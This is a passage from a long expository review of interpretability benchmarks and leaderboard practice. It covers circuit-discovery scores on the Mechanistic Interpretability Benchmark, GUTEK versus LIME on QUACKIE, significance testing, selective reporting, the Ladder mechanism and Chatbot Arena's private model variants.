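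The edges of this model's circuit are known, so the benchmark can compare a method's scores with them directly. It uses AUROC, which here is the probability that a method ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge outside it. Unlike CPR and CMD, AUROC also penalises a method for missing edges that the rest of the circuit can work without.

The table shows results on the public test set. Information flow routes use no interventions and connect two nodes if the output of one resembles the input of the other. UGS learns which edges it can remove while preserving the model's output.

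| Method | Known circuit: AUROC | GPT-2, IOI: CMD | GPT-2, IOI: CPR | Llama, multiple choice: CMD | Llama, multiple choice: CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, edges | 0.28 | 0.02 | 2.28 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 2.01 | 0.14 | 1.09 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.11 | 1.34 |
| Attribution patching with IG, nodes | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 1.96 |
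| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs is the best method on average, but EAP-IG-activations and two other methods in the table do better on the known circuit. Random scores got 0.44 on that circuit instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance.

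Activation patching does best on GPT-2 but worst on the known circuit, where it tends to rank the right edges below the wrong ones. This is surprising because activation patching measures each edge's effect exactly, while EAP only estimates it. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have run activation patching on too few examples because it is slow. They also point out that testing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

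Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example of this second problem. When GPT-2 solves IOI, some attention heads copy the right name to the output, and backup heads take over if those heads fail. Replacing the activations of the main heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. When the researchers also prevented later parts of the model from compensating, the drops were 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups. The same problem arises in FunnyBirds when the network can recognise a bird by either of two parts.

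The benchmark also favors methods that resemble its scoring procedure. EAP did better with counterfactual values than with average activations in most columns, which Mueller and colleagues expected because the scoring also replaces activations with counterfactual values. They also count a node as all of its outgoing edges, so methods that select whole nodes quickly reach the circuit size limit.

### Sparse autoencoders and neurons

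A method has to divide the activations into features before it can find a causal variable. Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a very large set, in the hope that each feature has a clear meaning. Mueller and colleagues compared published sparse autoencoders for Gemma and Llama with neurons (the single numbers in an activation vector) and with principal components. For each, they trained a mask to choose which features to swap.

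Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns its own directions in the activations by training on swaps with known outcomes. As a baseline, Mueller and colleagues swapped the whole vector. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in percent, averaged over layers.

| Features | Position of the right choice (Gemma, multiple choice) | Country of a city (Gemma) | Carry (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
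| DAS | 79 | 57 | 52 |
| Neurons | 56 | 50 | 52 |
| Principal components | 55 | 51 | 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48 | 48 | 41 |
| Whole vector | 43 | 49 | 35 |

Sparse autoencoders scored lower than neurons in 14 of the 16 published comparisons, the same in one, and one point higher in the other. On the benchmark's website, Mueller and colleagues add that the autoencoders' results vary widely, sometimes approaching those of the best method and sometimes those of the worst.

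Part of the gap may come from how the swap works. A sparse autoencoder cannot reconstruct an activation vector perfectly, and the benchmark keeps the original input's leftover part. If that part contains information about the country, for example, the swap cannot change it. This is a weakness of sparse autoencoders used for this purpose. But the result applies to these particular autoencoders and to variables that researchers chose in advance, so it is weaker evidence about whether such features could reveal something unexpected.

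The tests also assume that the variable exists in the model. No method did well on the carry in addition, and the results for Gemma were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that these models may not use a carry at all. A low score could therefore mean that the method failed or that the researchers were wrong about how the model adds.

### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, used the benchmark for a competition in 2025. According to BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), entrants uploaded either a score for every edge or node, or nine circuits containing between 0.1% and 50% of the edges. The organisers evaluated the submissions on the private test set. Each entrant could submit twice a week.

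The organisers ran only the circuits that entrants had produced with their explanation methods, whereas EXACT was designed to run the method itself. Running only the circuits works for large models and slow methods, but it cannot confirm that the described method produced the circuit. For causal variables, entrants uploaded a trained program that converts activations into features and back.

Four teams entered ten methods, as Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report. Three of the teams worked on circuits:

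- Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. Their hybrid ensemble averages the scores of three versions of EAP and of edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to keep.
- Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, changed how the circuit is selected from the scores. They recomputed the scores on resampled training data to find edges with a consistent sign, reserved a share of the circuit for strong positive edges, and replaced the usual greedy selection with integer linear programming.
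- Brunello and colleagues scored complete paths from the input to the output instead of single edges, a method they call IPE.

| Method | GPT-2, IOI: CMD | Qwen, IOI: CMD | Qwen, multiple choice: CMD | GPT-2, IOI: CPR | Qwen, IOI: CPR | Qwen, multiple choice: CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| EAP-IG-activations (baseline) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 |
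| Activation patching (baseline) | – | – | – | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| IPE | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The hybrid ensemble has the highest CPR in all three columns, but Mondorf and colleagues submitted results for only these three of the 11 combinations. Nikankin and colleagues covered nine, and their CPR was higher than that of EAP-IG-inputs in seven but higher than the best baseline's in only three.

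Improvements in CMD were small, partly because the baselines left little room for improvement. Nikankin's team beat the best baseline in only two of nine columns and tied it in two others, although Arad and colleagues describe the team's CMD scores as especially strong. On multiple choice with Llama, the team's CMD was 0.45, while EAP reached 0.09. IPE did well on GPT-2, but its CMD on Qwen was closer to a random circuit's (0.72) than to the other entries'.

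Some baselines in these tables probably come from the wrong test set. Arad and colleagues label all the results as private, but the baseline scores on the ARC questions exactly match the public results in *MIB*. On the challenge questions, *MIB* gives EAP-IG-inputs a CPR of 0.98 on the public set and 0.31 on the private set, although its CMD is 0.22 on both. Three versions of EAP show a similar drop in CPR with almost no change in CMD, so a fault in the private evaluation seems more likely than a failure to generalise. Nobody in the shared task entered a circuit for the challenge questions.

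The only team in the other track, Hirlimann and colleagues, added nonlinear functions to DAS. On the city questions with Llama, this raised accuracy from 75% to 84% for the continent, from 58% to 70% for the country and from 63% to 72% for the language. The change made little difference to accuracy on multiple choice and none on the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible nonlinear method can find a variable that the model does not contain. A hidden test set does not rule this out, because a method that computes the variable itself can also do so for new prompts.

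### The leaderboard in 2026

The leaderboard stayed open after the shared task. In September 2026, the new method in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which learns its scores through training, held first place with an average of 5.6. This is presumably its CPR, since a lower CMD is better. The full model contributes 0.25 to every CPR, so the smaller circuits must have had an average faithfulness of about 7, weighted by size, which means they favoured the right answer far more strongly than the full model did.

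CPR allows this by design, because its purpose is to find the parts that help, and leaving out parts that interfere should raise the score. But a circuit with a faithfulness of 7 is a poor description of how the full model behaves, and a reader who looks only at the CPR ranking might not realise this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that their method, JuntaLearner, beat Matryoshka attribution's published circuits on CMD on the public test set. They also report that removing JuntaLearner's circuits did more damage to the task, even after they subtracted the damage to other tasks.

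The leaderboard has a second summary, Score, which passes each result through the function 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) before averaging, so that no single column dominates. This compresses the CMD results. A perfect CMD of 0 becomes 0.50 and a random circuit's 0.75 becomes 0.68, so the difference between them is less than a fifth of the scale.

Several newer methods have been scored outside the leaderboard. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) uses the official software on the public test set, and its method beats EAP and EAP-IG on both CPR and CMD in five of six settings. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the best CMD on three of five tasks with Llama, but takes the older methods' results from *MIB*.

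The benchmark does not appear to have had a second shared task. BlackboxNLP (2026) instead announced a challenge for its 2026 workshop to test how robust published results are, including how they compare with random and trivial baselines.

### Can faithfulness identify the better circuit?

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests whether the better of two equal-sized circuits scores higher on faithfulness. The researchers edited known circuits to make competing versions, then compared their faithfulness with their behaviour on new data. On an InterpBench model, no edited circuit scored higher than the original. Between two edited circuits, the worse one scored higher in 4.5% of cases when activations outside the circuit were replaced with those from other prompts (counterfactual values), 9.9% with average activations and 18.2% with zeros. On another task, the error rate rose from 4.4%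 with counterfactual values to 53.4% with zeros. These results support the benchmark's use of counterfactual values, though even with these the worse circuit sometimes scores higher.

An average over prompts can also hide failures on individual ones, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out. But scoring each prompt separately can exaggerate small errors. Suppose the full model's preference for the right answer exceeds the empty circuit's by 4 points on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the tested circuit's preference exceeds it by 4 and 0.3. The tested circuit's faithfulness scores are then 4 / 4 = 1 and 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, which average 2. Summing the differences before dividing gives 4.3 / 4.1, or about 1.05. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) recommends summing first, because a large error on a prompt with a tiny denominator does not indicate a major fault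 in the circuit.

Barez, Wu and colleagues also criticise ratios of this kind in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), because the ratios can fall below 0 or rise far above 1. They recommend a version limited to values between 0 and 1, which two of them had already proposed. This version would prevent large overshoots from dominating an average, but it would also have to distinguish a circuit that matches the model from one that exceeds it.

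More than a year after MIB appeared, Barez and colleagues conclude that the field still lacks widely accepted evaluation standards. They want researchers to test whether explanations are complete, stable and useful to people, as well as faithful, but say nobody has yet turned these criteria into shared benchmarks. They suggest more synthetic tasks with known circuits, and leave open whether explanations of a model's internal workings have an objective ground truth.

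## What keeps the rows of a shared results table comparable

Two rows of a results table are comparable if their scores differ only because of the explanation methods. QUACKIE meets part of this condition, because every method explains the same two models. But it does not fix how often a method may query the model, or whether the method scores words or sentences. Rychener and colleagues changed both when they added a row for their own method, GUTEK.

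### GUTEK, a new row on QUACKIE

GUTEK deletes whole sentences, whereas LIME deletes words. It queries the model first on copies of the text that lack one sentence, then on copies that lack two. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the model's output from the sentences present in each copy, and uses each sentence's coefficient as its score.

The table shows IoU in percent, the share of texts in which a method ranked the answer sentence first. The other methods sum their word scores.

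| Method | Model runs per text | SQuAD, RoBERTa | SQuAD, ALBERT | Reddit, RoBERTa | Reddit, ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUTEK | 10 | 88.55 | 90.53 | 71.62 | 76.86 |
| GUTEK | 100 | 91.38 | 90.53 | 80.62 | 86.98 |
| LIME | 10 | 37.70 | 38.47 | 31.35 | 35.34 |
| LIME | 100 | 58.04 | 69.90 | 50.33 | 69.02 |
| Saliency | 1 | 74.74 | 91.12 | 57.57 | 85.26 |
| SmoothGrad | 5 | 60.98 | 91.28 | 50.32 | 84.51 |

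The new row weakens the original paper's main advice to use white-box methods whenever the model's internals are available. On RoBERTa, GUTEK with 100 runs scores 17 to 23 points higher than Saliency on all five test sets. On ALBERT, the two methods' scores are close on most of the test sets.

GUTEK's score of 90.53 appears three times in the ALBERT columns, for SQuAD with 10 runs, SQuAD with 100 runs and the new Wikipedia articles with 100 runs. Its HPD and SNR scores are also the same in all three places. Three different experiments are very unlikely to agree on three metrics to two decimal places, so at least some of these values are probably copying errors.

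If a sentence's importance means the effect of deleting it, errors in QUACKIE's ground truth cannot explain most of the gap between Saliency's score of 74.74 and 100. Deleting the answer sentence left RoBERTa's output at "answerable" in about 38% of the SQuAD texts, so even a perfect explanation method might have scored far below 100%. But with RoBERTa, GUTEK ranked the answer sentence first in 91% of the texts, including at least three quarters of that 38%. It may have detected small drops in probability that did not change the output, or changes that appeared only when two sentences were missing.

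### Why GUTEK scores higher than LIME

GUTEK's lead over LIME has several possible causes, and the published runs do not fully separate them.

GUTEK scores the same unit of text as the ground truth, while a word-based method can find the right region and still get the example wrong when its word scores are added up. GUTEK's procedure also resembles the deletion test that Rychener and colleagues used to check the ground truth. This resemblance gives it a smaller advantage than You's single-part removals had on FunnyBirds, because QUACKIE's ground truth comes from the position of the answer, not from the deletions.

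There are also far more ways to delete words than sentences. Rychener and colleagues count 137.7 words and 5.1 sentences in an average SQuAD text, which gives about 2.8 × 10⁴¹ subsets of words but only about 34 of sentences. Twenty runs would cover 58% of the sentence subsets and almost none of the word subsets. With 100 runs, LIME's regression also has fewer observations than the roughly 138 coefficients it has to estimate, while GUTEK's estimates five or six coefficients from 10 runs.

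GUTEK's own budget of 10 runs is tight for the Reddit texts. They average nearly nine sentences, so that is barely enough to delete each sentence once, and in a 12-sentence text some sentences are never deleted. Going from 10 to 100 runs adds 9 points on Reddit with RoBERTa but only 3 on SQuAD.

Rychener and colleagues also argue that deleting scattered words produces text unlike anything the model has seen. They trained a classifier to distinguish a model's internal representations of original texts from those of altered ones, a task where chance accuracy is 50%. For BERT on Wikipedia texts, the classifier was 81% accurate when five random words were missing and 57% accurate when one sentence was missing. For RoBERTa, the figures were 86% and 70%, so a missing sentence was still fairly easy to detect. These were general-purpose versions of the models, and an altered text that looks unusual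 does not always lead to a wrong output. The experiment therefore makes it plausible that unusual text affects QUACKIE scores, but does not measure by how much.

A run of LIME with sentences as its units would have helped to separate these causes. If it had reached about 88% with 10 samples, GUTEK's way of choosing deletions would have added little. A comparison with LIME given enough samples is also missing.

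### What LIME's usual budget would have cost

Rychener and colleagues estimated that running LIME with its usual 5,000 altered texts per explanation would take close to 200 days on their hardware, half of an Nvidia Tesla K80 graphics processor. The estimate appears to cover all five test sets and both models. With 100 altered texts per explanation, one test set took about 10 hours per model. Using 5,000 would take 50 times as long, or about 500 hours, and repeating that for all ten combinations of test set and model would take about 5,000 hours, or 208 days.

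LIME could have been tested with its usual 5,000 samples per text in less than the full 200 days by using a random subset of texts. On SQuAD, RoBERTa took 7 hours for 5,597 texts with 100 samples each, or 0.045 seconds per sample. At that rate, 500 texts with 5,000 samples each would have taken about 31 hours. The resulting score would have had a standard error of about two percentage points, which is small compared with GUTEK's 30-point lead over LIME with 100 samples.

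The GUTEK paper reports in a footnote that GUTEK still scored higher than LIME with 1,000 samples on a random subset of texts, but it does not give LIME's score. LIME's small sample budget is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it may explain much of it.

No single query budget is fair to every method. With 10 queries per text, GUTEK is clearly the better choice, which matters to someone who pays for every query. A researcher with one important prediction to explain may be willing to run 5,000. To be useful to both, a table could give each method's score at several budgets, as QUACKIE does for 10 and 100. It should also report how many gradient calculations white-box methods use. In QUACKIE, Integrated Gradients uses 50 per text and Saliency only one, although neither counts as a sampling method.

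### What each benchmark fixes and who computes the score

The benchmarks differ in what they hold constant and in how much a reader has to take on trust.

| Benchmark | Same for every row | Left to the researcher | Who computes the score | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUACKIE | models, texts for each model, metrics | budget, unit, aggregation rule | the researcher, who sends in the results | no stated rule for old rows |
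| CLEVR-XAI | images, questions, masks | model, settings, pooling rule | the researcher, in a separate paper | "LRP" means different variants in the 2020 and 2022 results |
| EXACT (prototype) | models, hidden test images, metrics | the method's code, including its budget | the platform, in a container | the platform could rerun submitted code |
| OpenXAI | models, data, metrics | budget and settings | the researcher, with a check by the organisers | 2022 rows stayed up after the scoring changed |
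| FunnyBirds | images, body parts, scoring code | network and settings | the researcher, in a separate paper | later papers copy the 2023 scores |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark | models, tasks, counterfactual inputs, circuit sizes | method and budget | the organisers, on a private test set | organisers could rescore uploaded circuits |

Researchers add a method to QUACKIE by running the published code and submitting their results as a pull request, a proposed change to a public code repository. This procedure doesn't show whether the scores came from the described method or how many settings the researchers tried before submitting.

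EXACT would have run the method itself, removing most of the need for trust. Clark and colleagues' reason for supplying trained models was that a model's accuracy affects how well explanations of it score. This problem can affect CLEVR-XAI and FunnyBirds when a later paper trains a new network and compares the scores of its explanations with published ones.

Adding a method to a benchmark only adds a row to the results table. Adding a metric requires the attributions behind every existing row, and adding a model or dataset requires someone to run every existing method again. If QUACKIE's maintainers added a current language model, the old rows would lack results for it until someone ran those methods on it. Until then, averages over all columns would not be comparable between old and new methods.

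### When a lead is too small to count

On SQuAD with ALBERT, SmoothGrad scores 91.28 and Saliency 91.12. Each score is a share p of n = 5,066 texts, so its standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.91 × 0.09 / 5,066) ≈ 0.004

or 0.4 percentage points. The gap between the two methods is 0.16 points, which is eight texts.

Both methods explained the same texts, so a more exact test can use only the d texts where exactly one method is right. If the methods are equally good, the difference in their numbers of correct texts has a standard error of about √d. A difference of eight would be at least two standard errors only if d were 16 or less. SmoothGrad adds random noise, so d is very probably more than 16 out of the 5,066 texts, and the table therefore does not show which method is better.

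The same calculation can also detect small differences that the separate standard errors would miss. If one method got 25 more texts right than another, a difference of half a point, and the two disagreed on only 60 texts, the difference would be more than three standard errors. But the calculation requires knowing which texts each method got right, and QUACKIE's table gives only averages.

The figure of 0.4 is probably somewhat too low, because several SQuAD questions refer to the same paragraph and an awkward paragraph can cause several errors at once. The figure also doesn't account for randomness in the explanation methods. LIME and SmoothGrad scores can change with the random seed, and only repeated runs would show by how much.

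### Best-of-variants reporting

The more variants of a method a researcher tests, the more likely one is to score well by chance. Suppose the variants are equally good and their scores vary independently, with a standard error of 0.4 points. The best score should then exceed the true score by about 0.2 points on average with two variants, and by about 0.6 with ten. The difference is smaller on a shared test set, because the variants' errors are partly correlated.

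Reporting the best of several variants raises the score more if the variants really differ. Suppose two methods have possible settings that average 80%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If one researcher tries one setting of the first method and another tries ten of the second, the second researcher should report about 84.6%. That setting may well be better, but the higher score comes from more tuning rather than a better method.

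In QUACKIE's published results, for example, SmoothGrad on RoBERTa scores higher with the sum than with the max on SQuAD (60.98 to 59.48), but lower on the new Wikipedia articles (60.29 to 61.45). Someone who chose between sum and max on SQuAD and kept that choice would report 60.29 for the new articles, while someone who took the best value in each column would report 61.45.

QUACKIE shows this choice by printing both rules. Comparing each method's best row still favors LIME, because it has four rows and GUTEK has two. Stating the number of variants tried would let readers discount a small lead.

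### Repeated testing and the Ladder

Researchers can't tune directly on hidden test data, but they still learn something about it from every score they receive. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem in prediction competitions, where participants predict hidden labels and see a score after each submission.

An artificial example shows how a participant can exploit the scores. Suppose someone submits 101 lists of random guesses for 1,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. Each list will score close to 50%. The participant then flips every answer in the lists that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote across all the lists. The combined list should score about 60% on the leaderboard, but it would still get 50% on new data.

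Competition platforms such as Kaggle deal with this mainly by limiting how often participants can submit, and to some extent by rounding scores. Blum and Hardt observe that the possible error under Kaggle's method grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so a hundred times as many submissions can make the error ten times as large.

Their alternative, the Ladder, shows a new score only when it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin. Let Rₜ be the error rate shown after submission t, and η the margin:

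- If the new error rate is below Rₜ₋₁ − η, the Ladder shows it, rounded to a multiple of η.
- Otherwise it shows Rₜ₋₁ again.

With a margin of 0.01 and a displayed error of 0.20, a submission with an error of 0.195 leaves the display unchanged, while one with an error of 0.184 lowers it to 0.18. The displayed error can fall only about 100 times, so the participant learns little from most submissions. Nearly all the random lists above would get the same displayed error, so the participant would not know which ones to reverse.

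Blum and Hardt prove that for k submissions and n test examples, the error of the displayed best score is at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

This grows very slowly with k, even if the participant uses every earlier score to design the next submission. They also prove that no method can do better than the order of √(log k / n). In their simulated attack, the accuracy of Kaggle's method fell quickly, while the Ladder's scores stayed close to the true values. On submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the two methods produced nearly the same leaderboard. Participants had overfitted little in that competition, so this result shows that the Ladder does no harm in ordinary use but doesn't show that it is needed there.

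The guarantee is loose for a benchmark of QUACKIE's size. With 5,066 examples and 100 submissions, the formula without its constant factor gives an error bound of about 0.14, or 14 percentage points. The actual error would usually be much smaller, but the guarantee doesn't justify ranking close scores.

The Ladder is usually run with one copy for each team, which also assumes that nobody uses several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, apart from logarithmic factors, so the organisers would need about ten times as much data if someone had ten accounts.

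For explanation methods, the Ladder would suit a platform like EXACT, which is designed to hide the test images but has no stated limit on submissions. The 2025 shared task of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark used a simpler remedy, a limit of two submissions a week. Neither remedy would help on QUACKIE or OpenXAI, where anyone can compute as many scores as they like on their own computer. The Ladder also has a drawback for scientific use, because it keeps an accurate record only of each participant's best result. Researchers who want to know how badly a common method such as LIME performs need an accurate score for it even when it isn't a participant's best.

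### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found selective reporting on a much larger scale in Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes between two anonymous answers to the same prompt. Their data covered about two million contests and 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025.

Some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in a single month before the release of Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied independently, we would expect the highest-scoring one to land about two standard errors above its true level. The real versions probably differed in quality, but readers could not tell how much of the published score was luck.

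The companies also received unequal amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the contests, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a separate test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is evidence that training on Arena data can improve a model on the Arena's kind of prompt, though it may not make the model better elsewhere.

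Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which submits models to Chatbot Arena and had complained about how rarely its model appeared. They disclose this in the paper. The complaint gives them an interest in the result, but others can check the number of private versions.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" first recommends publishing every submitted score permanently, including those of private versions. It also suggests a public limit on private testing, such as three versions at a time for each company. For explanation benchmarks with public test data, these rules would miss most selective reporting, because researchers can discard weak variants before submitting anything. The rules could work where organisers compute the scores.

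Chatbot Arena's organisers had quietly retired 205 of the 243 models, although the official list named only 47. Chatbot Arena calculates each rating from wins and losses against other models, so removing some models can distort the ratings of the rest. This finding applies less directly to QUACKIE, where a score such as an IoU of 74.74 does not depend on the other rows. Removing a weak method would leave the remaining scores correct, though it would hide a failure that readers might want to know about.

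### When nobody maintains the table

Many results tables become outdated because nobody adds to them. When Rychener and colleagues revised the GUTEK paper in August 2022, they listed all the methods then in QUACKIE. The list contained only GUTEK and the original methods from 2020, so no outside group had added a row in more than a year and a half.

The insurance company AXA, where some of QUACKIE's developers worked, still listed the benchmark's website among its publications in September 2025. An unofficial copy of AXA's list of code repositories, from April 2026, gives 9 November 2021 as QUACKIE's last update. Five of AXA's other repositories show the same date, so the update may have been routine maintenance rather than a change to the results.

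An inactive table can still be correct. QUACKIE's rows remain comparable because the models and texts have not changed. But the table leaves out several years of research, so its top row may not be the best current method.

A central website can also disappear. Papers with Code collected leaderboards from across machine learning and linked them to papers and software. It held more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards, according to a post by one of the site's creators that Coursera cites. Meta closed it in July 2025, and its address now leads to a page of popular papers at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. According to CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), the old data survives as an archive that nobody updates. CodeSOTA presents itself as the successor, so it has an interest in describing the old site as lost, but Coursera also reports the closure and the surviving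 data.

In the 2026 post *Reviving Papers with Code*, nielz_r, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, described a replacement in which AI agents read papers and build the leaderboards from the scores they find. This could keep far more tables up to date than volunteers can, but an agent that copies a number correctly can still put it in the wrong comparison. To avoid this, it would have to notice that 0.957 was a perfect score in OpenXAI's first version but not in its second, or that one GUTEK value appears in three places.

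Papers with Code also organised its tables by task, dataset and metric. An explanation benchmark needs to list the model being explained as well. Under "SQuAD 2.0, IoU", GUTEK's 88.55 and SmoothGrad's 91.28 would appear in the same column, although the first score is for explanations of RoBERTa and the second for explanations of ALBERT. SmoothGrad scored 60.98 on RoBERTa.

### Frozen versions, reruns and stored attributions

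The easiest remedy is to freeze each version of a benchmark. The organisers give the models, data and scoring code a version number, and start a new table whenever one of them changes. This would have prevented the confusion between OpenXAI's 2022 and 2024 scores. But freezing also preserves mistakes such as QUACKIE's misleading SNR, and each new table starts almost empty.

*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) offers software that makes it easier to fill a new results table by rerunning every method on a text classifier. A user can run eight explanation methods together on one model, so all the results come from the same software and the same examples. Two users who choose different models or settings will still get different tables, so the software makes comparisons easier within a study but does not create a shared leaderboard.

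Rerunning a method can also be slow. LIME with 100 samples would take about 100 hours for all of QUACKIE on the original hardware. Rerunning also requires that the method's code still works, which becomes less likely as the software it depends on changes.

Storing the raw attributions avoids much of this work. Thermostat, a 2021 collection of precomputed attributions for text classifiers, does this. For QUACKIE, a method has to explain about 70,000 combinations of text and model. With about 138 words per text and four bytes per score, the attributions take up roughly 40 megabytes per method, and storing them is far easier than running 100 hours of computation.

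With the stored attribution files, anyone could apply a new metric to the old rows, replace the sum with the max, or break ties differently. They could also count the texts on which SmoothGrad and Saliency disagree, and easily check the repeated GUTEK values. Testing a new model, a larger sampling budget or new texts would still require running the methods themselves. Nor could anyone confirm from the files alone that the named method produced the attributions.

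Leaderboards for language models already publish records of this kind. Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs the HELM leaderboards, publishes every request to the models and every response, along with software to reproduce the results. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a shared file format that records who produced a score, which model they tested, which settings they used, and how to interpret the result. The format can also store the output on each example. An explanation benchmark could use a similar format with added fields for the explanation method, its budget and its attributions.

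### A reporting checklist

Researchers can supply some of the missing information even if a benchmark does not ask for it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, published in July 2026, proposes a checklist of ten items for studies that use attributions. Three of them bear directly on shared tables:

- The model and the exact output explained, such as a probability or the raw score before it becomes a probability.
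- The unit that receives a score, and any grouping, change of sign or rescaling afterwards.
- The sampling budget, the random seeds and the variation between runs.

The other items include the baseline input, the way the method represents a missing feature, and known weaknesses in the setting. One worked example describes Integrated Gradients on an image classifier with 200 steps. The result differs by less than 1% from a calculation with 2,000 steps, so a larger budget would hardly change the attribution. In QUACKIE's LIME rows, however, going from 10 to 100 samples raised the score by 19 to 36 points.

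The survey also proposes a series of checks for when two methods disagree. Researchers first confirm that both methods explain the same output in the same units, then compare their baselines and how they treat missing features. Next they compare each method with itself at a larger budget. They should report a real difference between the methods only if none of these checks explains the disagreement. GUTEK and LIME explain the same output but differ in their units, in what they delete and in how close their budgets bring them to a stable answer. By this standard, the 30-point gap shows that GUTEK is much better at QUACKIE's task under a small budget, but not that its way of sampling and fitting is better than LIME's.

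The survey describes the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard, and does not test whether it makes results easier to reproduce. The checklist is meant for papers that report attributions, so it leaves out some things a leaderboard needs, including the benchmark version, who computed the score, and how many variants the researchers tried. Researchers could therefore complete all ten items for the best of 50 settings without mentioning the other 49.
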